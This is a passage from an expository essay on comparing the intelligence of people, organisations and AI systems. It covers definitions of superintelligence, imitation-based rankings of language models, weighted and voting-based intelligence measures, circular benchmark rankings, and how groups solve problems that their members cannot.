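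That concession also means the relation is no longer transitive. Suppose "virtually all" means nine domains out of ten. If A beats B in nine and B beats C in nine, A may beat C in only eight. Ten solvers can even form a circle in which each beats the next in nine of the ten domains.

In another respect, these definitions are stricter than unambiguous superiority, because they require a large lead. A machine that solved every problem people solve and one more would be unambiguously superior to them, but it would not be a superintelligence under these definitions.

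On Yudkowsky's scale from subhuman to optimal, a superintelligence has to be either "strongly superhuman" or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The second option covers domains where a large lead is impossible. In noughts and crosses, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw, so the best machine can only tie with a careful child. Comparing the sets of problems that each solves allows such ties without a separate condition.

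The version of his entry posted on the forum LessWrong also covers problems that neither side can solve exactly, such as counting the hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence may get the number wrong, but no person should be able to tell in advance that its estimate will be 10% too low. Nor should anyone be able to find a plan that serves its goals better than its own. This in effect applies the graded comparison to how good an estimate or plan is given what anyone could know.

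*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting what one will observe and steering towards an outcome. We can score predictions objectively by taking the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Forecasters expect to score best under this rule by giving their honest probabilities, and the total is the same whether we treat rain and temperature as one question or two. Steering has no common score until we know which outcome is the goal. Ending up with a pineapple pizza is a success for Bob, who likes pineapple on pizza, but a failure for Alice, who hates it.

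This distinction affects what a problem has to specify. Forecasts are judged by what happens, so the rule for judging them can't be rigged. A planning problem has to state its goal, because otherwise two excellent planners with opposite aims will each look incompetent by the other's standard.

### Ranking solvers by imitation

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes an ordering that needs no list of problems. It generalises the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people conversing with it cannot tell it from a person. To compare A with B, a judge of type B converses with a hidden partner. Half the time the partner is another B, and half the time it is an A instructed to imitate B. The judge then guesses which it was. A ranks at least as high as B if the judge is right in at most 50% + ε of games, where ε is a small error margin. A ranks strictly higher if it passes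 this test and B fails when the roles are swapped.

If B could solve a problem that A could not, a judge of type B could ask about it and expose A as the impostor. The problem class is therefore the set of problems that B thinks to ask about and can check.

This ordering is not automatically transitive. One might argue that if B can imitate C, and A can imitate everything B does, then A can imitate C. But the test of A against B shows that A can imitate C only if the judge happens to ask for it. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, therefore assume that B, as judge, asks its partner to imitate C with at least some probability ζ, and then judges the result much as C would. If A passes against B with margin α, and B passes against C with margin β, then A passes against C with margin

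ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ.

γ measures how far B, when imitating C as judge, differs from the real C. δ is the chance that A imitates C less well when asked directly than when asked while already imitating B. If α, β, γ and δ are all 0.01 and ζ is 0.1, the margin grows to 0.13, so C may be right 63% of the time. If ζ is only 0.02, the margin exceeds 0.5 and the theorem guarantees nothing, since even a judge who is always right beats chance by only 0.5. The researchers do not claim that current language models meet the theorem's assumptions.

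Nine language models available in April 2026 played the game in 2,160 trials. With the margin at zero, the relation was just under 60% transitive. The models' average scores still ranked them in roughly the same order as established benchmarks, which is some evidence that scores in the game depend on ability.

Mitropolsky wrote in his original proposal that any two agents are comparable, but later results contradict this. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged each other, each was right about 76% of the time, averaged over games with a real copy of the judge and games with the imitator. At any margin below 0.26, neither model ranks at least as high as the other, so they are not comparable.

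Private knowledge is a problem here too. If every B stores a password and asks its partner for it, no outsider can pass, however capable. Mitropolsky and colleagues address this by letting A question a B before the game. In their trials, this changed Gemini's imitation of Opus from clearly detectable to essentially undetectable.

A deeper weakness is that imitation is one skill among many. An aircraft company can solve every problem that one of its engineers can and still fail to pass for her in conversation. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, had already objected that a machine substantially more intelligent than a person might well fail the original Turing test.

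The trials support this objection. When Opus was free to ask anything, it caught Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, in 24 of 25 games. When it was told to ignore style and identity and ask about substance, it caught Qwen in only 7 of 25. In the first set, it seems to have been recognising Qwen's style more than its mistakes. Asking Opus for harder questions raised the figure from 7 to 15.

The result also depends on how well the judge can recognise copies of itself. GPT-5.4 did so in only 7 of 39 games. A judge that nearly always answers "not me" is right about half the time against any imitator, so almost any imitator can pass given a modest margin above chance. Gemini, for example, fooled GPT-5.4 in only 2 of 38 games, but GPT-5.4's overall accuracy against it was still just 56%. Mitropolsky and colleagues accept that the game's agreement with benchmarks does not establish that it measures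 general intelligence.

### Matching every rival in the long run

Smith's definition is close to the graded version of unambiguous superiority. In his account, an intelligence test consists of one program that produces an endless series of problems and another that scores the answers. One solver is more intelligent than another if, as time goes to infinity, it does at least as well on every test and better on some. He allows only problems whose solutions a fast program can check, which excludes tasks such as composing a good tune, because a person would have to judge the result.

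Smith argues that it is possible to build a solver that eventually does as well as any rival on every test at once, even though we would expect this definition to leave most pairs of solvers unranked. The solver works through all possible programs in order, adding a new one to its collection after each problem. It calculates how well each program in the collection would have done on the problems so far, and uses the one with the best record to answer the next problem. Any rival program is somewhere on the list, so the solver will eventually reach it or find something at least as good. The solver spends half its time running the best program so far and half looking for a better one, so once it has found the rival program, it takes at most about twice as long as the rival does.

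This need not conflict with Putnam's result that no learning machine is the best. Smith compares his solver only with rivals whose running time stays below some fixed power of the length of their input, and he allows the solver itself to exceed that limit.

But finding the right program can take far too long, because the search time doubles with every extra bit in the rival's code. A program of 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters, is one of roughly 10³⁰ candidates. At a billion candidates per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. Smith cites a rough estimate that the biological blueprint for human intelligence fits in either 2.4 million or 32 million bits, depending on the model. Even at 2.4 million bits, the number of possible programs has more than 700,000 digits.

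Smith concedes that the obvious versions of his solver are useless in practice. He also argues that no method could avoid the exponential search in the worst case, because a method that did could find the secret keys of ciphers that cryptographers believe are secure.

Because the definition allows unlimited time, it ignores both the computation required and every failure before the solver finds the right program. An aircraft maker needs a wing design once, within a few years, and cannot wait for a solver to improve over an endless series of similar problems. With the time and computing power available to any person or firm, Smith's solver would solve almost nothing, and an ordinary engineer would solve far more.

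## Partial superiority: when each solves problems the other cannot

In the four-problem example, the aircraft maker and the AI system are incomparable, because only the firm solves problem 2, the cabin layout, and only the AI system solves problem 4, the autopilot proof. To say which is more intelligent overall, we have to give each problem a weight and add up the weights of the problems each side solves. Both sides solve the other two problems, which add the same amount to each total, so the firm has the higher total if problem 2 weighs more than problem 4, and the AI system does if problem 4 weighs more.

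In larger classes, too, only the unshared problems affect the result. Suppose A solves 900 problems that B cannot, and B solves one that A cannot. B can rank higher only if its one problem outweighs the other 900 together. Most people would reasonably call A more intelligent, even though A is not unambiguously superior. If the numbers were 40 and 35, a small change in the weights could reverse the result. A claim of partial superiority is therefore more informative with an estimate of how much the weights would have to change to reverse the result.

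People who call a solver "more intelligent overall" may mean that it solves more problems, that it solves more important ones, or that it does better on the average problem from some source. A count of problems depends on where one problem ends and the next begins. If we split the cabin layout into one problem for economy class and one for business class, the firm solves four problems to the AI system's three, although neither has changed. Importance depends on who is judging, since an airline may care most about the cabin and a safety regulator about the autopilot. An average depends on the source. If a consultancy receives thirty questions about cabins for every request for a proof, the firm will do better on the consultancy's average problem. Claims about averages are the easiest to check, because the consultancy can record the questions it receives, but the result may not hold for anyone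 else's questions.

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that, averaged over all possible problems, AI was already smarter than any individual person, though perhaps not smarter than humanity as a whole. Machines could translate between hundreds of languages and win most games. A single AI agent could in principle combine all such abilities, whereas one person cannot learn everyone else's skills. AI could also do things at which people cannot compete, such as telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke.

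But the no-free-lunch theorems show that all methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. Yampolskiy replies that the theorems don't apply to an agent that can choose among many algorithms. This seems wrong, because a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. His conclusion could still be true if some problems have more weight than others, but then he would need to specify the weights.

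### A weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a weighting that covers every problem a computer could pose. The intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ.

An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best it can do is always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.

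K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop, while a trillion random digits almost always have high complexity. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth.

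There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Under their weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

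The formula can rank two agents even when each does better than the other in some environments. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Deep Blue gets more reward at chess, and the learner gets more in many simple environments. The learner scores higher overall because the formula gives little weight to environments that take a fairly long program to describe, such as chess. This is a sensible result for a measure of general ability, but the overall score doesn't show which agent is better at chess.

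The score cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet these have almost no effect on an agent's score. A realistic wing-design problem takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so an aircraft maker's main skill would hardly affect its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this particular formula.

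### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. Legg and Hutter expected this number to be small for reasonable machines. But even a change of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

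Leike and Hutter later showed that the choice of reference machine can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose agents A and B start with different actions. One reference machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where A's first action brings the maximum reward for ever and B's brings nothing. On that machine, A scores above 0.999 and B below 0.001. Another machine gives the opposite result.

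Even AIXI, which has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another. Any behaviour that a computer can carry out can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right machine. For example, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives no further reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

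Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. They report that one attempt, based on how easily machines can imitate each other, had no solution. Another approach is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, and vice versa, but someone must still choose the standard. An ordinary programming language would probably give unsurprising results for agents of very different ability, but two closely matched agents might swap ranks when scored with a different language. The formula therefore still depends on somebody's choice of weights, made indirectly by choosing a machine.

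### Environments as voters

Alexander avoids numerical weights by treating the comparison of two agents as an election in which the environments vote. The candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equally intelligent". Each environment votes according to which agent earns more reward in it. All leads count equally regardless of size, whether 10,000 or 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that for every environment there is another that is identical except that all its rewards are multiplied by 10,000.

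The election needs a rule for turning votes into a result, and three requirements seem reasonable. If all voters prefer one candidate to another, the result should rank that candidate higher. The order of two candidates in the result should depend only on how the voters rank those two. And no single voter should be a dictator who always decides the result, since that would amount to testing agents in only one environment. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more candidates and a finite number of voters, no rule that always produces a consistent ranking can meet all three requirements.

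To see why, call a set of environments a "winning bloc" if one system must rank above another whenever it does better in every environment in the set. Suppose A does better than B throughout one winning bloc, and B does better than C throughout another. A must then rank above C, but A is certain to do better than C only in the environments that belong to both blocs. The overlap of two winning blocs must therefore be a winning bloc as well. Majority rule fails this test because, with three environments, the majorities {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap only in environment 2, which is not a majority. The ranking must also decide every comparison, so for any set of environments, either that set or all the environments outside it must form a winning bloc. With finitely many environments, we can keep taking overlaps until we reach a winning bloc with a single member, a "dictator" that determines the ranking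 whatever happens in the other environments.

With infinitely many voters, this process can continue forever. Kirman and Sondermann proved in 1972 that the rules meeting the first two requirements correspond to families of winning blocs called ultrafilters, and that some of these have no dictator. Alexander therefore calls A more intelligent than B if the environments in which A does better form a winning bloc in a chosen ultrafilter. This comparison is transitive and covers every pair of agents, and adding a third agent never changes the order of the other two.

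But mathematicians can prove only that ultrafilters without a dictator exist; nobody can write one down. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently. Suppose A does better in every environment that opens with an even number, and B does better in every environment that opens with an odd one. In some ultrafilters the "even" environments are a winning bloc, which makes A more intelligent, and in others the "odd" environments are, which makes B more intelligent. Alexander accepts this, reasoning that different ultrafilters may measure different types of intelligence.

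Alexander also proves that a team which looks at the opening number and lets its better member act always ties with one of its members under his method. Yet if A and B form such a team, it does as well as A everywhere and better in the odd environments, and as well as B everywhere and better in the even ones, so it is unambiguously superior to both. His method gives no credit for covering a colleague's weaknesses, which is one of the main reasons for having an organisation.

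### Test results as elections

Any real set of tests is finite, so Arrow's theorem applies to every method that uses only the order of the solvers on each test. Averaging scores avoids the theorem because it also uses the size of each lead, but it assumes that a five-point lead in law means as much as a five-point lead in physics. Comparing solvers in pairs by which one wins on most tests can give contradictory results only when there are at least three solvers.

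Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe a circle of wins among three programs that play the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. No rating that gives each program a single number can reproduce this circle. Elo ratings, the standard system in chess, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

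Circles also appear when the same models are judged by several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studied how accurate, fast and brief models' answers were on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three older models ranked as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
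| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two criteria out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The researchers found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. Ranking models by their average place removes the circles but breaks Arrow's second requirement. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had outranked. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

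The circular rankings come mostly from mixing measures of accuracy and efficiency. When Gordienko and colleagues used three measures of accuracy, majority voting always gave a consistent ranking. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so in only 81% of cases. Someone comparing which problems each model solves would set a time limit and a required level of accuracy, instead of counting each measure as a separate vote. If circular rankings remain, the researchers recommend publishing a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it.

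### Who chooses the tests

Averages also count near-identical tests more than once, so an average over ten arithmetic tests and one law test mostly measures arithmetic. Balduzzi and colleagues propose "Nash averaging", which sets the weights through an imaginary game. One player chooses a mix of solvers, and the other chooses the mix of tests on which those solvers do worst. The weights are those at which neither player can gain by changing their mix. Adding copies of a test does not affect the result.

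Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. Earlier results had suggested that the best programs of the time played better than people, but under Nash averaging the human tied with them for first place. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

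This shows how much the choice of games had mattered, but not that the new weights are right. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on which solvers take part, and that users may have good reason to disagree with them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the result may rest on only a few tests, and that a method that ignores copies cannot give important tests more weight. An aircraft maker that faces the same kind of wing problem every week, for example, has reason to count that problem more.

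Scores can also mislead because developers have trained a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place, assuming that training on a test makes the model the best at it. In a collection of 24 reasoning tests taken by 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tests if average score decided the ranking, 12 under majority voting, and 22 if the ranking used the average share of rivals that a model beats on each test. This last method was the hardest to rig, but it normally gives the same order as average place, so a newcomer can reverse the order of two other models, which breaks Arrow's second requirement.

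### When one number is enough

A single score loses little information if abilities rise and fall together. In people they largely do. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common the *g* factor. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives the example of the SAT, a US college admissions test, where verbal and maths scores have a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is similar, at 0.76.

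The post argues that "intelligence" is a useful word in the same way as "strength". The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother in every way anyone would think to test, so there is no need to list the tests. There may be no definite answer to whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights. Likewise, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

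Even when maths and verbal scores have a correlation of 0.72, many pairs of people are incomparable because each person leads on one test. If scores follow a bell curve, the person with the better maths score also has the better verbal score in about 76% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. If we add a third test that is equally correlated with both, one person leads on all three in 63% of pairs, compared with 25% for unrelated tests. A single score based on the *g* factor is therefore informative, but it cannot replace the separate results.

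AI models' scores seem to share a factor too. Astral Codex Ten notes that GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 at both parts of the SAT. Gordienko and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 which found that a few dimensions, sometimes almost a single one, account for much of the variation in benchmark scores. This supports using one number to compare models that are far apart in ability, such as successive generations. Closely matched models still rank in a different order from one subject to another, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did on *OWE-Bench*.

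Finding one common factor in people's abilities and another in AI models' abilities would still not put people and models on the same scale. People's abilities go together partly because health and schooling affect all of them, and models' abilities go together partly because more computing power and training data affect all of them. A person who could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would probably also read well, but a pocket calculator cannot read at all. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's point that intelligence tests include only tasks people can do. The *g* factor therefore does not measure ability at tasks that no person can do, some of which a machine might solve.

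### Many dimensions

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, which different minds combine in different ways. He therefore rejects the picture of a ladder with animals on the lower rungs, people higher up and machines about to overtake them, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people cannot, and a calculator excels at arithmetic. Kelly adds that we have no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence.

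Kelly is right that many pairs of minds have no natural order, but some pairs do. One solver can be at least as good as another on every dimension and better on some, however many dimensions there are. Fewer pairs can be ranked as dimensions are added, just as fewer can be ranked on larger problem classes, but Einstein would still outrank the toddler on any reasonable list of intellectual tasks. Kelly predicts that no single entity will do everything better than we do, and this could be true or false only if being superior on every dimension has a meaning.

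He supports the prediction by arguing that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist, just as a Swiss army knife is a mediocre screwdriver. He adds that machines as a class can outdo people physically, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

Trade-offs limit what a design can achieve with given resources. A solver with more resources can avoid many of these trade-offs by keeping a specialist for each job. An aircraft maker employs both aerodynamicists and lawyers, and an AI system can call on a chess program when it needs to play chess. A firm costs more than any one specialist, so how much trade-offs matter depends on the resources available. Only testing can show whether any AI system outdoes people at everything.

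Kelly's complaint about the phrase "smarter than humans" is still partly right, because people often use the phrase without saying at what. We say that people are smarter than chimpanzees, but Astral Codex Ten concedes that this isn't true in every way. The phrase normally means partial superiority under any weighting of the problems that most people would accept. That claim is meaningful, but it allows for the less intelligent side to be better at something important.

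### Abilities fitted to different niches

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, make the more radical objection that intelligence does not belong to individual minds. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, tools and companions. They compare it to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not alone. An agent that does well in one setting will often do badly in another. They conclude that intelligence is tied to particular contexts and tasks, and that comparisons between niches, cultures or even individuals are "at best challenging and at worst incoherent".

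Much of this fits comparison by problems solved, which already counts equipment as part of the solver. But two solvers can still attempt the same problem, each with its own equipment and in its own setting. If we ask an engineer in her office and an AI model in a data centre how much fuel an aircraft will burn, we can compare their answers. Barack and Jaegle's argument is a good reason not to assume that the one with the better answer would also do better elsewhere.

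Their conclusion is more convincing for tasks that exist only in one niche. A bat finds moths by their echoes, and it is hard to say what it would mean to give a lawyer the same problem. She could study a recording of the echoes on a screen, but that would be a different problem. There may be too few problems that both the bat and the lawyer could attempt for a comparison to be worth making. This differs from being incomparable in the sense that each solves something the other cannot, which would require problems that both could attempt.

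Companies and AI models work on much more similar problems. They increasingly receive the same requests, often from the same customers, in the same languages and with the same deadlines. A customer who asks both an engineering firm and an AI model for a wing design can test the two designs in the same wind tunnel.

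## How organisations solve problems no member could

If an aircraft maker only passed each question to an employee who already knew how to answer it, the firm could solve only the problems that at least one employee could solve alone. To solve more, employees have to combine their work by pooling judgements, working at the same time or dividing the required knowledge among themselves. Cooperation also has drawbacks, which outweigh the benefits on some problems.

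### Pooling judgements

Suppose 11 engineers vote on which of two alloys will crack first, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The probability of this is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k engineers out of 11. It comes to 75%, and with 101 engineers it would be 98%. At a required success rate of 70%, none of the 11 engineers solves this problem, but the group does. The effect also works in reverse. If each engineer is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right 25% of the time.

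Averaging similarly improves numerical estimates. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* summarises a 1924 experiment in which group averages came closer to an object's true weight than individual guesses did, and larger groups did better. If each guess is typically off by 10 grams and the errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses is typically off by 10/√100 = 1 gram.

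The gain disappears when all members make the same errors. If all 11 engineers repeat the same test report, and the report is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. If they repeat the report half the time and otherwise judge independently, the majority is right in 68% of cases, and even a million voters could not exceed 80%. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) models voters who can use several pieces of evidence, some of them shared. In most of the environments studied, accuracy peaked at a limited and often small number of voters. Random variation in a small group's votes sometimes lets it avoid an error that the shared evidence would cause in a large group.

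A large group can also do worse than a small one because some questions mislead most people. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos argued this in a 2018 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018). Suppose 70% of questions are easy and the rest are deceptive, and each voter is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 40% of the time on the deceptive ones. A single voter then gets 75% of questions right, a majority vote among five gets 79%, and a majority vote among 11 gets 77%. A majority vote among 101 gets only 71%, because it is almost always wrong on the deceptive questions.

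### Working in parallel

One clerk adding up 1,024 numbers must do 1,023 additions. If 512 clerks each add one pair, 256 of them then add pairs of the results, and so on, the total is ready after ten rounds. The clerks still do 1,023 additions between them, but they do many of them at once, as Van Zandt (1994) explains in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*. Hiring more clerks cannot reduce the number of rounds, because a subtotal can cover at most two numbers after one round, four after two, and all 1,024 only after ten.

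In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, the economist Radner (1993) based a model of the firm on calculations like this one. Managers in the model can process only a limited amount of information at a time, and Radner looked for the hierarchies that need the fewest managers for a given delay. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe the fastest design. Each of P clerks starts with an equal share of the N numbers and takes one unit of time to read each number and add it to a running total. Every second clerk then passes a subtotal to a neighbour, who adds it to their own. The clerks repeat this step, halving the number of clerks still working each time, until one has the answer. The job takes N/P + log₂ P units of time.

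One clerk needs 1,024 units of time to add 1,024 numbers, 32 clerks need 32 + 5 = 37, and 512 clerks need 2 + 9 = 11. The last figure is 11 instead of 10 because reading the first number also takes a unit. The first 31 extra clerks save 987 units, and the next 480 save only 26. The shape of the hierarchy also matters. In Radner's design, the top clerk adds raw numbers like everyone else and receives reports from clerks of different ranks. A simpler arrangement, with 32 clerks and a boss who only adds their subtotals, takes 64 units.

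The same hierarchy can choose the best of many options by comparing them in pairs. Schulte and Grüner show that when managers sometimes discard the better option by mistake, Radner's design finds the best option more often than two more regular hierarchies do. Suppose one comparison in ten goes wrong. With 512 managers and 1,024 options, the best option has to win ten comparisons, so it is chosen with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A single manager who compares each new option with the favourite so far will pick the best one less than 1% of the time, because if the best option comes up early, it has to win hundreds of comparisons. But that manager could reach 35% by running the same knockout tournament alone, with a notepad and enough time.

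Van Zandt and Radner (1996) point out in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* that one person with enough time, or several generations working in turn, could do almost any computation that a group can. Parallel work therefore expands the range of problems that can be solved only if there is a deadline. Firms usually have one because their information goes out of date.

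Van Zandt's example is a head office that divides a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. By his formulas, a head office that deals directly with 1,024 shops bases its decisions on data 14 periods old. If 32 divisions look after 32 shops each, the divisions can use data nine periods old, with about 4% more calculation in total. The head office's data are then 18 periods old, because it has to wait for the divisions. Delegation can do harm even when managers cost nothing. Van Zandt and Radner note that if conditions change fast enough, a manager may do better to read today's newspaper than to listen to a subordinate's summary of the previous five days.

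### Division of labour and stored knowledge

Suppose designing an airliner takes ten specialities, and each engineer has an independent one-in-ten chance of knowing each one. Only one engineer in ten billion would know all ten. A random team of 50 engineers would cover all ten with a probability of (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)¹⁰, or 95%, and a firm that hires for the specialities it lacks would need far fewer people.

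Dividing a problem among specialists works only if they can do their parts without knowing much about each other's. Someone who designs a wing does not need to know how the landing gear folds, as long as the team has agreed how much room the gear will take up. Reaching such agreements is a large part of the work, and a specialist may have to give up a better wing design because it breaks one of them.

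Stored knowledge saves people from repeating each other's work. AI Impacts notes that teaching someone how to do a task often takes less work than letting them figure it out. Suppose 20 engineers each spend a year finding out why a different kind of joint fails. One engineer working alone would need 20 years to learn all this. If each report takes one day to write and one day to read, all 20 engineers can know all 20 lessons after a year and 20 days. The reports help only if the next engineer can find and understand them.

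### What cooperation costs

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, or 6 pairs for four people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends ten minutes of that with each colleague. The total time left for other work peaks at about 120 people and falls to zero at 241.

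A hierarchy needs far fewer links than a group in which everyone communicates directly with everyone else. If everyone except the head reports to one superior, a hundred people need only 99 links. But a message may pass through several people, and if each of five handovers preserves 95% of what matters, only about 77% arrives.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for how far a group falls short of what its members' abilities would allow because of poor coordination or motivation. For example, if four people each have an independent 40% chance of finding a solution, at least one of them will find it 87% of the time. If such groups give the right answer only 70% of the time, the process loss is 17 percentage points. Perhaps a quiet member had the solution and nobody listened, or everyone left the effort to someone else.

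Members may also want different things. Suppose three of the 11 voting engineers always back the alloy that their own department makes, which is the right choice half the time. The majority is right 95% of the time when that alloy is the right choice, but only 32% when it isn't. Overall, the majority is right 63% of the time, hardly better than one honest engineer.

Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, studied this drawback of delegation. A boss who lets subordinates deal with the people below them has less information to process but faces new incentive problems. In their model, these problems disappear if the boss can monitor each person's contribution well enough and the parties sign their contracts in a particular order. The monitoring condition is demanding for design work, where it is often hard to tell who contributed what.

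### Three kinds of problem

How much a group gains depends on how the problem is built.

| Kind of problem | Example | What more people add | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It splits into parts | Checking a company's accounts | Speed and specialist knowledge | The work of dividing and recombining |
| The best member sets the level | A riddle | A better chance that somebody sees the answer | The others have to recognise it |
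| It needs one long chain of thought | A proof in which each step builds on the last | More chances to catch a mistake | The steps cannot overlap |

Few problems can be divided completely among people. If 90 days of a 100-day job can be shared out and the other 10 have to be done in sequence, nine people need 20 days, and no number of people can finish in 10.

If each person independently has probability p of solving a riddle, the probability that at least one of k people solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 10%, this is 34% for four people and 88% for twenty. When p is zero, it stays zero however many people try.

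Adding people to a long chain of thought hardly speeds it up, but it can make it more reliable. A person who gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes the whole chain correctly in 36% of attempts. If a colleague catches and corrects three out of four mistakes as they occur, the success rate rises to 78%. If solving a problem requires a success rate of at least 70%, the pair can solve this one and neither person could alone.

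Most large problems combine these structures. The work of designing an airliner can be split into thousands of parts, but a single part may depend on one person's idea, and some calculations can't start until others are finished.

### Groups against their best members

Marjorie Shaw published one of the first careful experiments on group problem solving in 1932. She gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. Two of the puzzles involved getting people across a river in a small boat, under rules such as never letting cannibals outnumber missionaries. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

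Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, objected that Shaw's groups may have done better only because four people are more likely than one to include someone who can solve the problem. They calculated that, if so, a group would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, where p is the probability that one person working alone solves the problem.

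| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Groups expected to solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

The formula accounts for most of the groups' advantage on two puzzles, but not on the missionaries puzzle, which no individual solved. Lorge and Solomon suggested that the puzzles have two stages, and that one member may solve the first and another the second. Suppose 30% of people can do only the first stage, 30% can do only the second, and nobody can do both. A random group of four would still have a 55% chance of including both kinds of people. This explanation fits the results on the puzzle about husbands and wives, where 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong but none of the groups did.

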